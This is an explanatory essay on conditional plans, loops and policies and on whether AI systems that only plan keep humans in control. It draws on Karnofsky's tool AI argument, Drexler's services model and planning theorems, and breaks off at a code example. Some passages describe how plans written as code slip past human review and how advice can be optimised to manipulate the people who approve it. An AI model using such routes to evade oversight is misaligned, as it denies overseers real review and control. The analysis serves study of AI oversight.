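# AI-generated plans with branches, loops and code, and how they bring back closed-loop control

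## Open-loop plans, closed-loop control and the idea of an AI that only plans

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out in advance what to do to reach a goal. The system that produces the plan is the planner, and whoever or whatever carries it out is the executor, which could be a person with a printed list, a robot or a program on a server. One machine can be both, but some proposals for making advanced AI safer depend on separating the two roles, so that the AI only produces the plan and somebody else decides whether to carry it out.

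How much safer it is to have an AI only plan depends on what a plan may contain. A person can read through a list of ten steps before the first one is carried out. But a plan can also contain tests, loops, sensor readings and calls to other software, and current language-model systems often write their plans as programs. The steps the executor takes then depend on what happens along the way. The terms for this difference come from control engineering and are older than AI.

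### A sprinkler with a timer and a sprinkler with a sensor

A lawn sprinkler on a timer might run for twenty minutes at six every morning, in drought or downpour. Engineers call this open-loop control because nothing that happens on the lawn affects what the sprinkler does next. It is cheap and simple, and it works well enough while the weather stays close to what the owner expected. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025), in *Soil Moisture-Based Irrigation Controllers*, estimates that more than 28 million American homes have in-ground sprinklers, typically run by a clock. The agency says owners often choose a schedule for the height of the growing season and may never adjust it.

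Adding a moisture sensor to the lawn lets the system cancel the morning's watering whenever the soil is wetter than a preset level. This is closed-loop control, because the sprinkler changes how wet the soil is, and the sensor's measurement of the soil changes what the sprinkler does. EPA estimates that this saves an average home more than 15,000 gallons of water a year.

The sensor reading is an observation, which here means anything learned about the world after the planner has issued the plan, including a value returned by software that the plan calls. If an owner studies the forecast and the soil type for a week before setting the timer, the sprinkler still runs open-loop, because all of that information came in before the schedule was final.

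### The definition

Number the steps of a plan 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write a_t for the action at step t and o_t for the observation that arrives after it. A plan, in the most general sense, is a function that gives each action from the observations so far:

a_t = π(o_1, …, o_(t−1))

The first action has no observations to depend on. The plan is open-loop exactly when no a_t changes with the observations, whatever they turn out to be. It is closed-loop when at least one action differs between two possible histories. The function π, a rule with an answer ready for every possible history, is a policy, and an open-loop plan is the special case in which the history makes no difference to the answer. (A clock does not spoil this. The step number t already carries the time, so a timer that switches on at six is open-loop even though it has a clock inside.)

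Textbooks describe AI agents in the same way. According to the course notes *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, which draw on Russell and Norvig's 2021 textbook, an agent's choice can depend on its built-in knowledge and everything it has perceived so far, but not on anything it has yet to perceive. On this account, specifying the agent's choice for every possible sequence of perceptions defines its behaviour.

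Suppose a sprinkler's schedule covers a week, and the sensor reports only "wet" or "dry", once between each morning and the next. The timer's plan has seven entries, one per morning. A policy needs an entry for each possible history of readings. That means one entry for the first morning, two for the second, four for the third, and so on up to 64 for the seventh, or 127 in total. The one-line rule "water unless the last reading was wet" specifies all 127. A very short text can therefore describe a lot of different behaviour, and a reader does not see the 127 entries written out.

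Suppose it doesn't rain that week, and every reading is "dry". Both sprinklers water on all seven mornings, and their logs are identical. The one with the sensor is still closed-loop, because a wet reading would have stopped it. Whether a plan is open-loop depends on what it would do under every possible history, so trying out an AI's plan once can't establish that it is open-loop.

A straight-line plan is written as a fixed list of actions with fixed arguments, which are the values that fill in an action's details, such as "twenty minutes" or the address on an email. The term describes the plan's text, whereas "open-loop" describes its behaviour. People easily confuse the two because a fixed list usually produces fixed behaviour.

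The text of a plan doesn't always show whether the system running it is open-loop or closed-loop. EPA notes that a moisture sensor can be added to an existing clock-based irrigation controller. The schedule is still a straight-line plan, and the clock sends the same signals every day, but what comes out of the sprinklers now depends on the soil. Someone who inspects only the schedule will wrongly call the system open-loop. A plan with a branch or a loop can also be open-loop. "If the soil is wet, water for twenty minutes; otherwise, water for twenty minutes" contains a test but is open-loop, and so is a loop that repeats a fixed step three times. Branches and loops in the text are therefore only a reason to look closer.

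### Why separate planning from acting?

The best-known case for an AI that plans but does not act is in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend gifts to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He summarised the institute's use of that term as a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. He complained, among other things, that the institute took for granted that such a machine would be an agent.

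His alternative was a tool, which he contrasted with an agent using two short sets of instructions. Both begin, "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D." The agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A." The tool's is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate results it would probably have, and which other actions also score well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

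A year earlier he had sketched the idea as a program in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program turns the user's request into a scoring function. It then goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome and keeps the best action found so far. The last line is `report($leading_action)`. Replacing that line with an instruction to execute the action would turn the tool into an agent.

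This argument combines two separate reasons for thinking the tool is safer. The simpler one is that a person sees the plans before anything is done. *Tools versus agents* illustrates this with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, to kill everybody and to cure all diseases. Anyone reading the list would reject the first, whereas an agent that scored it highest would already be carrying it out. The other reason concerns motive. Neither line of the tool's instructions is an order to increase P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive, though it might be mistaken, as a route can be.

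In the exchange with Tallinn, he called the tool "an enormously dangerous entity" because anyone who had one could use it for any goal. He argued that the danger would then come from the user.

Tallinn objected that the separation is too easy to undo, because someone need only connect a trivial "master" program that asks the tool questions in a loop and acts on the answers. His example was a program that keeps asking which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the car to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person." This no longer holds for language models, because connecting a model's output to something that runs it is now easy, and many reasonable people do it every day.

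Even in 2012 the appeal to ordinary software was shaky. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, his response to Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) of the Singularity Institute pointed out that most software acts without first suggesting the action to a person for approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders this way. Yudkowsky also doubted that reporting a plan is the easy part. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the people reading the proposal may have no way to check that the protein will fold as promised, and would have to take it on faith. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later argued on economic grounds that agents will win out over tools.

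He wrote that whoever decides to build such a system ought to understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human", and admitted that he had not got far in saying it precisely himself.

### Planning as a bounded service

K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, approached the question from engineering practice. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each with its own task, and planning is one of them. His worked example is the design of engineered systems, where the means (materials, time, money) are finite and the ends are also limited in space, time and value. People will want systems that can discuss what to build, explore candidate designs, estimate how each would perform, and then make proposals and explain them.

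He divides the job among several components. One talks with the client and turns sketches and wishes into an informal description, which a second turns into a technical specification. The core then repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Designs that pass screening and compare well with rivals may be deployed, and experience in use informs later designs. No component has the task of optimising the state of the world at large. He treats human oversight as part of the work, because much of design consists of finding out what people want.

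Drexler grants that the distinction between an advisory system and an agent "can blur", because advice affects the world through the people who follow it. His remedy is to be careful about what the advice is optimised for. Let V be the value of the outcome and p the probability that the client accepts the advice. A system optimised for results maximises

p · E[V | accepted] + (1 − p) · E[V | refused]

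and whenever acceptance beats refusal, it can raise the total by raising p, that is, by making the advice more seductive. A system optimised for results *given acceptance* maximises only E[V | accepted]. The probability p has dropped out, and with it the gain from manipulating the client's choice. Drexler adds that competition between developers may favour seductive advice anyway.

### When the reported action is a program

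Karnofsky's two instruction sets don't limit what A can be. With Google Maps, A is a route, a list of turns that the driver can look over before setting off. A could also be a sprinkler program that reads a soil sensor each morning, waters if the soil is dry, and waters for longer if it has been dry for ten days in a row. A system that calculates this program from D and explains it clearly to the owner is still a tool by the two-line test. Once the owner loads the program and goes on holiday, the program determines every morning whether to water, using sensor readings that were not in D, and no person sees the decision before it takes effect.

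Karnofsky considered a related worry, that a tool would have to gather data in order to score its options. He answered that the tool takes its data, D, as fixed, apart perhaps from a small, predetermined set of safe ways to fetch more. If more data would help, the tool's output can include that fact and a proposal for collecting it. This answer covers data that arrives while the tool is calculating, but not a sensor reading inside the reported program, which arrives after the tool has finished and the review is over.

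Drexler's account has the same gap, and he treats it as an advantage. He argues that people can keep strategic decisions for themselves without losing speed, because long-term strategies may contain "prompt, conditional actions with large-scale consequences". His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners revise over years but which provides for an overwhelming counterstrike within a very short time. People who choose such a strategy have chosen a policy, in the terms above. Drexler's argument about manipulation also covers only the choice of plan. It removes the incentive to talk the client into accepting the plan, but E[V | accepted] is still higher for a plan whose later steps steer people well, including the client. A plan that can react to what people say has more ways to steer them.

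A plan that leaves out feedback is also more likely to fail. "Complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops," Karnofsky wrote in a different part of the same essay, where he argued against launching an untested AGI on the strength of a theory. With Google Maps, the driver provides the feedback by seeing that a road is closed and asking again. A program can take over that job, and can even contain the loop that Tallinn feared somebody else would write. The human may then have very little left to do. Under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the tool argument, one commenter jokingly gave Karnofsky's sketch the goal of peace on earth and followed its final `report` with a prompt to press Enter to achieve it, then described a world two years later with nothing left but sunshine and crickets.

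When a plan itself reads sensors and chooses what to do, the person who runs it has approved a rule rather than a list of actions. Some might argue that running such a program is simply acting, so planning and acting were separate in name only. The approval still counts for something, but how much depends on how many different things the rule could end up doing and how many of them the person had considered.

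## How an if-then branch turns a plan into a policy

Someone who reads a seven-day watering schedule on Sunday knows what the sprinkler will do on Thursday. If the schedule includes the line "if the soil is wet, skip the morning", the reader knows only that the sprinkler will do one of two things on Thursday, depending on a sensor reading that nobody has yet.

A plan with such a line is a conditional plan. It contains tests whose results the executor learns only while carrying out the plan, and those results determine the later steps. The philosopher John Pollock calls this a contingency plan in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*. He explains that agents need such plans because some decisions depend on knowledge they cannot have until the plan is under way. The planner can still settle in advance how to make those decisions. Once we know what can serve as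 a test, we can count the courses of action that the tests might select.

### Tree programs

An executor can follow an if-then branch only if it can tell whether the condition holds. *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2002) gives an example with four actions, all of them always possible. The executor may either do *d* and finish, or do *a* first and then *b* if a certain condition holds and *c* if it doesn't. Some complete run begins with *a* whether or not the condition holds. But an executor that does *a* and has no sensor for the condition gets stuck, because it knows that either *b* or *c* is right but can't tell which.

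One proposal for IndiGolog, a language for programming robots, is that a planner should hand over a program whose next step the executor can always work out from its initial knowledge and its sensor readings so far. The executor then has no planning left to do. Such a program is called "epistemically feasible" or, more plainly, "directly executable".

One of the four, Hector Levesque, had already worked on this question in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (Levesque, 1996), which treated plans as programs in a small robot language with yes-or-no sensing. He counted a plan as correct if the robot would know from the outset that the plan leads to the goal. He applied this standard to a small example plan and to versions of it that had redundant sensing actions or lacked necessary ones.

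A tree program is a conditional plan of an especially simple form. It is one of these:

- the empty program, which ends at once;
- an ordinary action, followed by a tree program;
- a sensing action that finds out whether some condition holds, followed immediately by "if it holds, continue with this tree program, otherwise with that one".

A tree program has no loops, and each test concerns what the executor has just sensed, apart from some trivial tests that the formal definition allows for technical reasons. A straight-line plan is a tree program that never uses the third form. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if a tree program can be carried through to the end, the executor always knows what to do next. This is easy to believe, since the executor gets the answer to each test right before needing it.

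### What a plan loses by having no loops, or no sensors

Ordinary programs have many more constructs than lists and trees do. The language underlying IndiGolog, for example, has loops, concurrent processes, interrupts and a command to wait for a condition. Two of the paper's theorems show when a planner restricted to trees, or even to lists, still misses no good plans.

By Theorem 7, any directly executable program without sensing actions has a straight-line plan that ends in the same situation. In this formalism a situation is the entire history of actions since the start, so the two plans consist of the same actions in the same order. The original program may be full of ifs and whiles, but its executor gets no new information as it runs and has to work out each step from what it knew at the beginning. There is therefore only one possible next step at each point, and someone could have written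 down the whole sequence beforehand.

Theorem 5 allows sensing but requires a known limit on the number of steps. Any directly executable program with such a limit has an equivalent tree program, again in the sense of producing the same actions. The proof shows how to write the tree by following the program from its first step and writing down each action. After a sensing action, one works out the rest of the program twice, once for a yes answer and once for a no, and joins the two results with an "if". Each branch ends where the program stops.

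A loop that runs three times, each time reading the soil sensor and watering if the soil is dry, can be written as a tree of if-then branches. The tree has one sensor reading at the top, two below it and four below those, making seven readings in the text and eight possible paths. It needs no loop or variables to store earlier readings, because the executor's position in the tree already records everything it has learned. The number of steps must be limited so that the conversion ends. "Keep watering until the soil is wet" has no such limit, so no finite tree can represent it.

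Any plan with a known limit on its steps can be written out as a tree, however elaborate its code, though the tree may be far longer than the code. If the plan includes no sensing, the tree is just a list of actions. To judge whether a plan is a policy, a reviewer should check where it takes in information and whether that information affects any action.

The theorems make the strong assumptions that the same agent plans and executes, that its knowledge of the world is accurate, and that sensing gives yes-or-no answers. The last assumption is easy to relax for sensors with finitely many possible values, because an executor can read them one binary digit at a time. A reading with 1,024 possible values, for example, takes ten yes-or-no questions. As of 2002, it was an open problem whether something similar holds for sensors with infinitely many possible values.

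This approach also assumes that nothing outside the plan interferes during execution, which won't hold on real lawns or in real offices. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that an outside event can make the chosen plan impossible to carry out. They propose a monitor that detects this and searches for another plan, so planning resumes during execution.

### Counting the action sequences

A straight-line plan of n steps can produce one sequence of actions. If the plan can vary only by stopping early, it can produce at most n + 1 sequences, because it can stop after any number of actions from 0 to n. A plan with k yes-or-no tests in succession can produce at most 2^k, since each test can double the number of possible sequences.

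A ten-step plan that may stop anywhere can produce 11 sequences of actions. A plan with ten successive tests can produce up to 1,024, and one with twenty can produce more than a million. The true number can be lower, because two branches may lead to the same actions, or one test may determine the result of a later one.

A ten-step list that can only be cut short has 11 possible sequences, and a person who has read the list has in a sense read them all, since each is the beginning of it. A branch can contain actions that appear nowhere else in the plan, so the reader has to follow each branch separately. The work doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of sequences, though. If a sprinkler waters or skips on each of ten mornings, depending on a sensor, there are 1,024 possible sequences, but the plan fits on one line and the reader can easily check both options. The reader may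 still overlook what happens when the options combine. Skipping one morning is harmless, but if the sensor is stuck at "wet", the sprinkler will skip all ten.

Planners have trouble with many branches too. De Giacomo and colleagues note that conditional planning becomes impractical with more than a few sensing outcomes, unless the programmer advises the planner which conditions to branch on.

### The tiger problem

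People accept the extra sequences because feedback can make a plan much better. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) show how with a small example. A person faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The person can also listen, which has a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After either door is opened, the problem resets and the tiger is again placed behind a random door.

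Suppose the person has exactly three steps and chooses one of three actions (listen, open left, open right) at each. There are 27 straight-line plans. In such a plan, the person may hear the tiger but cannot use what they hear, so each opening is a guess worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. Because of the reset, a second guess is no better than the first. A plan with j openings is therefore worth −45j − (3 − j), which is highest when j = 0. The best open-loop plan is to listen three times and never open a door, which is worth −3.

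Now suppose the third action can depend on the first two readings. If the person is right about the safe door with probability p, opening it is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average. For this to beat the −1 from listening, p must be above 0.9. One reading gives a p of only 0.85, but two readings that agree raise it to about 0.97. If the two readings disagree, the person is back at 50–50. The sensible rule is to listen twice, open the door the readings indicate is safe if they agree, and otherwise listen again.

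| First two readings | Probability | Third action | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| both correct | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 | open a door, find the reward | +7.225 |
| both wrong | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | open a door, meet the tiger | −2.25 |
| one of each | 0.255 | listen again | −0.255 |

The first two steps contribute −2, so the total is −2 + 7.225 − 2.25 − 0.255 = 2.72. No three-step policy does better, because listening is the best first action with three or two steps to go, as Kaelbling and colleagues show. The policy scores 5.72 more than the open-loop plan, all from letting one of the three actions depend on what the person heard.

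They draw such a rule as a "policy tree", with an action at each node and an arrow for each possible observation. This one has seven nodes and four endings, but only three different action sequences, because two of the endings are "listen again". The rule leads to the tiger 2.25% of the time. The open-loop plan never does, because it never opens a door. The branch raises the plan's average payoff but introduces its only chance of meeting the tiger, so whether to prefer the policy depends on trusting the payoffs. If the true penalty for meeting the tiger were 1,000, the same rule would be worth −17.53.

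A branch is worth having only if the information is good enough to change the decision. Kaelbling and colleagues also consider a listener who is right just 65% of the time. Two agreeing readings then have a probability of about 0.78 of being right, which is too low to justify opening a door. With three steps, the best policy is to listen three times, as in the open-loop plan.

Pollock gives an example in which perfectly accurate information isn't worth buying. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, which earns $100 if it succeeds. On average, half the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. There are 300 chances to press a button, and between presses you can pay $1 to look at the table and see which blocks are left. Everyone Pollock asked immediately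 found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look.

The first press of any button is worth $55 − $2 = $53 on average. A block that remains after one press must be greasy, so a second press is worth only $10 − $2 = $8. With as many blocks as chances, there is always a fresh button to press, so knowing which blocks remain wouldn't change anything. With 600 chances, that knowledge becomes useful. About 135 blocks remain after the first round. Pressing only their buttons again is worth about $1,080, while pressing all 300 again blindly is worth $750, so the $1 look is worth more than it costs.

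### A limit on what feedback can add

The value of a look in these examples depends on the payoffs. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a limit on feedback that doesn't mention payoffs at all. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control by how far it reduces uncertainty about the state of a system. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

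A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 85% of the time has 0.61 bits, and a certainty has none. Write X for the state before the controller acts and C for the action it chooses. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits that knowing the action would tell someone about that state, and for open-loop control it is zero. Their bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

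where ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that a controller with feedback achieves and ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without feedback. Each bit that the controller gains about the system lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the open-loop maximum.

Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describes a closed-loop controller as an open-loop controller that starts from a narrower set of possible states. What the controller first learns about the state reduces the average uncertainty from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C). The action it chooses can then remove at most ΔH_open more. Someone who doesn't know which action it chose is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so the final entropy is at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open. Rearranging this gives the bound.

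The argument works only if ΔH_open is the open-loop maximum over every possible starting distribution, not only the one the controller faces. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a blog post explaining the theorem, defines it this way.

Their example amounts to a coin under a cup. A controller that doesn't look can turn the coin over or leave it alone, but neither choice makes the outcome less uncertain. A controller that looks first can turn over tails and leave heads, so the coin always ends up heads. It gains one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy, which meets the bound exactly.

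The tiger problem fits the same pattern. Opening a door blindly leads to the tiger or the reward with equal probability, so the outcome has 1 bit of entropy. Listening once and then opening the door that seems safe raises the chance of the reward to 85%, which lowers the entropy to 0.61 bits. The reduction of 0.39 bits equals the information in one reading.

But opening a door under that plan is worth −6.5 on average, so the information only reduces the loss. A person who instead opens the door the growl came from achieves the same 0.39 bits, because meeting the tiger 85% of the time is as predictable as avoiding it 85% of the time. Opening that door is worth −83.5 on average. The bound limits how precisely feedback can steer a system, regardless of which outcome it steers toward or how much is at stake.

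A game in *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* helps show that the slogan "one bit per bit" is also easy to misread. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random. The player enters a string, and if the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints its own string. The player tries to make the printout as predictable as possible. Without seeing any of the computer's string, the player can reduce the printout's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing the first digit lowers it to 4.85, and seeing two lowers it to about 4.6. The same calculation gives 4.11 for three digits and 2.83 for four. With all five, the player can always match the string, so the entropy is zero.

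So the fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy. This is consistent with the bound, which compares the total with open-loop control (five bits seen, five removed) and doesn't limit how much one more observation can add to the earlier ones. A reviewer who allows a plan one more sensor reading can't assume that its effect will be small.

The bound is also harder to apply to plans that alternate between observing and acting, because it covers only a single step of control. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak, and some strategies may violate it, because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action.

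The single-step bound does apply to a plan that does all its sensing before it acts, if C is the whole sequence of actions. A choice among N sequences can carry at most log₂ N bits of information, so the limit is about 3.5 bits for the ten-step plan that may stop anywhere, and 10 bits for a plan that chooses among 1,024 sequences.

Touchette and Lloyd's definition of open-loop control differs slightly from the one that matters for reviewing plans. Suppose a plan reads a broken sensor, whose output is random, and waters or skips watering depending on the reading. The action is independent of the soil's condition, so I(X;C) is zero and Touchette and Lloyd would class the plan as open-loop. By the definition used here, the plan is closed-loop, because the action still depends on input received during the run and the reviewer couldn't have known beforehand which action it would be.

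### Cases near the line

Even a plan whose only condition is "stop if anything looks wrong" is a policy by the definition, because whether the next action happens depends on an observation. In classical planning, a condition always sits at a fork, with separate steps for each answer. Pollock argues that when a planner weighs costs and probabilities, most conditions instead belong to a single branch, which the executor follows only if the condition holds. An abort check is a condition of this kind, and it applies to every step after it.

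Abort checks can improve a plan a lot. Suppose the fixed list "listen, listen, open the left door" in the tiger problem gets one check before the last step, so that the person opens the door only if both readings put the tiger on the right. Otherwise they listen again, since the problem has no option to do nothing. The plan is now worth −0.14, which is 2.86 better than the best open-loop plan. That improvement is exactly half of what the full policy gains, because the check can stop the person from opening a bad door but can't send them to the other one.

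Branches that can only stop a plan early are easier to review than forks, but they can still cause harm. A plan that opens a valve, fills a tank and closes the valve is safe if it finishes. If it stops after the second step, the valve stays open and the room floods. Someone who can influence the observation, for example by faking an alarm, can choose when the plan stops. A ten-step plan has only 11 stopping points, so a reviewer can and should check what state each would leave behind.

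If both branches of a test lead to the same actions, the plan is open-loop, like the sprinkler that waters for twenty minutes either way. Theorem 7 covers this case even if the executor never learns the test's result, because the executor doesn't need it to work out the next step. If the plan senses before the test, the sensing is redundant, but it is still an action and can have effects. For example, opening an oven to see whether a cake has risen lets out heat, whatever the baker does next.

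The branches also have to stay identical to the end, because a plan may do the same thing after "wet" as after "dry" for three days and differ on the fourth. In a tree program, a reader can check this by following both branches all the way down.

The plan "Wait until the soil is dry, then water for twenty minutes" contains no "if", and the sprinkler does only one thing. But the plan is closed-loop, because whether the sprinkler is running on Thursday morning depends on the soil. A log that lists the plan's actions without their times will look the same every week, so the count of possible sequences has to include waiting as an action to capture this dependence. If the plan checks once a day and gives up after seven checks, there are eight possible sequences, one for each day on which watering might start and one in which it never does. Without a deadline, the number of steps has no limit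 and Theorem 5 doesn't apply.

"Wait until six o'clock" is open-loop, like the sprinkler on a timer.

Waiting also shows how much depends on the assumption that nothing outside the plan interferes. If only the plan's own actions could change the world, waiting would be pointless, because the soil would either be dry already or stay wet forever. A "wait until" makes sense only when something outside the plan can change the condition, and whoever or whatever causes that change can affect when the plan acts.

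A branch that tests a fact the planner already knows doesn't turn a plan into a policy. If the planner knows the lawn has clay soil and writes "if the soil is clay, water for ten minutes, otherwise for twenty", the second branch never runs, so this is still a straight-line plan. But a fact can be settled before execution without the planner knowing it. In the tiger problem, the tiger is already behind one of two doors when the planner writes the plan, and listening doesn't move it. The planner doesn't know which door, so a growl heard during execution is still an observation.

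When the planner and the executor are separate, it also matters who knows the fact. This question doesn't come up in the setting of De Giacomo and colleagues, where a single agent does both jobs. Suppose the gardener knows the soil type but the planner doesn't. The gardener learns nothing during the run. But for anyone who reviewed the plan without knowing the soil type, there were two possible plans, and the gardener's knowledge selected one. It is safer to count any value that enters the plan after the review as an observation, even if somebody knew it all along.

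The same goes for a fact that the planner already knew but the plan looks up again. If the program fetches the soil type from a database every morning, it will probably get "clay" each time, but anyone who can edit the database can change that answer.

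## Loops and plans written as executable code

Suppose a planner has to write instructions for felling a tree without knowing how thick the trunk is. Each chop takes one unit off the thickness, and chopping is impossible once the tree is down. A straight-line plan, which fixes the number of chops in advance, therefore works for only one thickness. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) uses a version of this example in which the trunk is from 1 to 10 units thick. If all ten thicknesses are equally likely, the best straight-line plan has a one in ten chance of being right.

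The plan "chop, look, and repeat if the tree is still standing" works for all ten. Belle writes it as a finite-state controller, which consists of a finite set of control states, including a start and an end. Every state except the end has one action attached to it, and a transition rule gives the next state from the current state and the latest observation. This controller needs only two states besides the end:

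| Control state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | chop | B |
| B | look | A if the tree is up, End if it is down |

If the trunk is three units thick, the run goes like this:

| Step | State | Action | Thickness afterwards | Observation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | chop | 2 | nothing useful | B |
| 2 | B | look | 2 | up | A |
| 3 | A | chop | 1 | nothing useful | B |
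| 4 | B | look | 1 | up | A |
| 5 | A | chop | 0 | nothing useful | B |
| 6 | B | look | 0 | down | End |

The controller has no counter. It is in the same state at step 5 as at step 1, and the only record of the earlier chops is the condition of the trunk.

This loop can produce only ten action sequences, one for each thickness, and each is the beginning of the same twenty-step list of alternating chops and looks. The observations determine only when the plan stops, as with the abort checks in the previous section. A loop with a branch inside it can produce far more sequences.

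If swinging an axe at a fallen tree did no harm, a plan of ten chops would fell any of these trees without a sensor, but only because the planner knows that none of them needs more than ten.

### When nobody knows how long the loop will run

*Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) removes the limit. In its example, a woodcutter knows that some finite number of chops will bring a tree down, but doesn't know of any number that is sure to be enough. Repeatedly chopping and looking until the tree is down still works. Every run ends, though nobody can say beforehand by which step. Without being able to look, the woodcutter can't achieve the goal in the paper's sense, because achieving it includes knowing that the tree is down.

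A natural definition of a good plan gets this case wrong. Under it, a plan works if it either stops with the executor knowing the goal holds, or takes an action after which the rest of the plan works, whatever the executor then learns. Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2006), in *On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty*, prove that every plan that meets this definition has a limit on its number of steps.

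The ways the plan could continue form a tree. Each action has finitely many possible results, so each point in the tree has finitely many branches. If the plan had no limit on its steps, the tree would be infinite, and an infinite tree of this kind must contain an endless path (König's lemma). The plan would never stop on that path, so it wouldn't meet the definition.

The woodcutter's endless path is to chop, see that the tree is still up, and repeat forever. Sardiña, De Giacomo and colleagues had already explained the mistake in *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing* (2004). Any finite stretch of this path could happen. For example, a trunk that needs six or more chops gives five "up" readings in a row. But no tree produces the whole path. The remedy is to pick a tree first, check whether the plan works on it, and repeat the check for every possible tree.

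Now suppose that the "tree" might be a steel lamp post, which chopping can't bring down. Under the corrected definition, no plan is sure to succeed. Yet the two problems look exactly alike to the executor. In both, it either knows that the thing is up, knows that it is down, or has just chopped and hasn't looked yet, and the same actions lead between these three states of knowledge. So you can't tell whether the loop will end from the plan's text, or even from a complete list of what the executor might learn, because that depends on what the thing is made of. A reviewer who sees "repeat until the test passes" in a plan needs to find out what in the environment will eventually make the test pass.

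Belle asks how likely a plan is to work. In one of his examples, a tree has a 40% chance of being wooden and one unit thick, a 40% chance of being wooden and two units thick, and a 20% chance of being metal. A loop of chopping and looking succeeds with probability 80%, but if the tree is metal, the executor chops forever. Belle says no single definition of correctness is best here. One of his options is to accept a plan if its probability of success reaches a chosen threshold.

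A cap of two chops would fix this plan, because it ends the run on the metal tree and never stops work on a wooden one too early. But a cap can stop the work too early when actions are unreliable. In another of Belle's examples, each chop has a 10% chance of doing nothing. The loop still works unchanged, because the executor checks the tree after each chop and tries again if necessary. At this failure rate, a cap of two would leave 19% of the two-unit trees standing, while a cap of four would leave about 0.4%.

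Loops are more vulnerable to sensor errors than to failed actions. Suppose each look at a standing tree has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that it is down. If the tree takes ten chops to fell, the executor must correctly see it as standing nine times before the last chop. It will therefore stop too early about 37% of the time, compared with 5% if it had to look only once.

### A small language that is enough for any achievable goal

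Levesque asked in 1996 whether his small robot language was powerful enough for any goal that a robot could intuitively achieve. Two years later, Lin and Levesque (1998), in *What robots can do*, proved that it is, under an exact definition of "achieve". The language has a program for every effectively achievable goal, so they call it universal. They compare the theorem to the result that Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, can compute every function that is recursive in the mathematical sense.

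The theorem is surprising because the executor can be so simple. As Lespérance and colleagues describe it, the executor doesn't reason about the world or store sensor values. The theorem holds even though the language adds only loops to the sequences and branches of a tree program.

A goal is effectively achievable if some computable rule, which picks the robot's next action from its sensing results so far, leads to the goal from every starting state that fits the description of the world. Felling the tree is effectively achievable even with no limit on its thickness, but felling something that might be a lamp post isn't.

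As with the theorems about tree programs, this assumes yes-or-no sensing and accurate knowledge of what each action does. The robot also needs a way to record information, through actions such as making marks and reading them back. Programs in the language have no variables, so on their own they can distinguish only a limited number of different pasts. That isn't enough to follow a rule that compares the number of "wet" readings with the number of "dry" ones over a run of any length.

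The theorem also doesn't bound the program's running time or provide a way to find the program. Lespérance and colleagues wrote that the ideal would be a method for turning a proof that a goal is achievable into a program that achieves it.

The theorem shows that a planner limited to actions, sensing, branches and loops can still write a plan for every effectively achievable goal. The number of constructs allowed is therefore the wrong measure of how safe an AI's plans are. The same power makes the plans harder to review, because no general procedure can determine what every program in such a language will eventually do.

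How much a plan has to spell out also depends on the executor. Lespérance and colleagues consider one that can look ahead and reason about which choices will work. For this executor, they show that a single program is enough for any goal it can achieve:

*While you don't know that the goal holds, choose an action and do it.*

They observe that planning for such an executor is "absolutely trivial". The program has a loop and a test, so it has the form of a plan, but a reviewer would learn only the goal from it, because it leaves all the decisions that matter to the executor.

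### A million decisions in three lines

A sprinkler plan for twenty mornings could look like this:

```python
for morning in range(20):
    if soil_is_dry():
        water(minutes=20)
```

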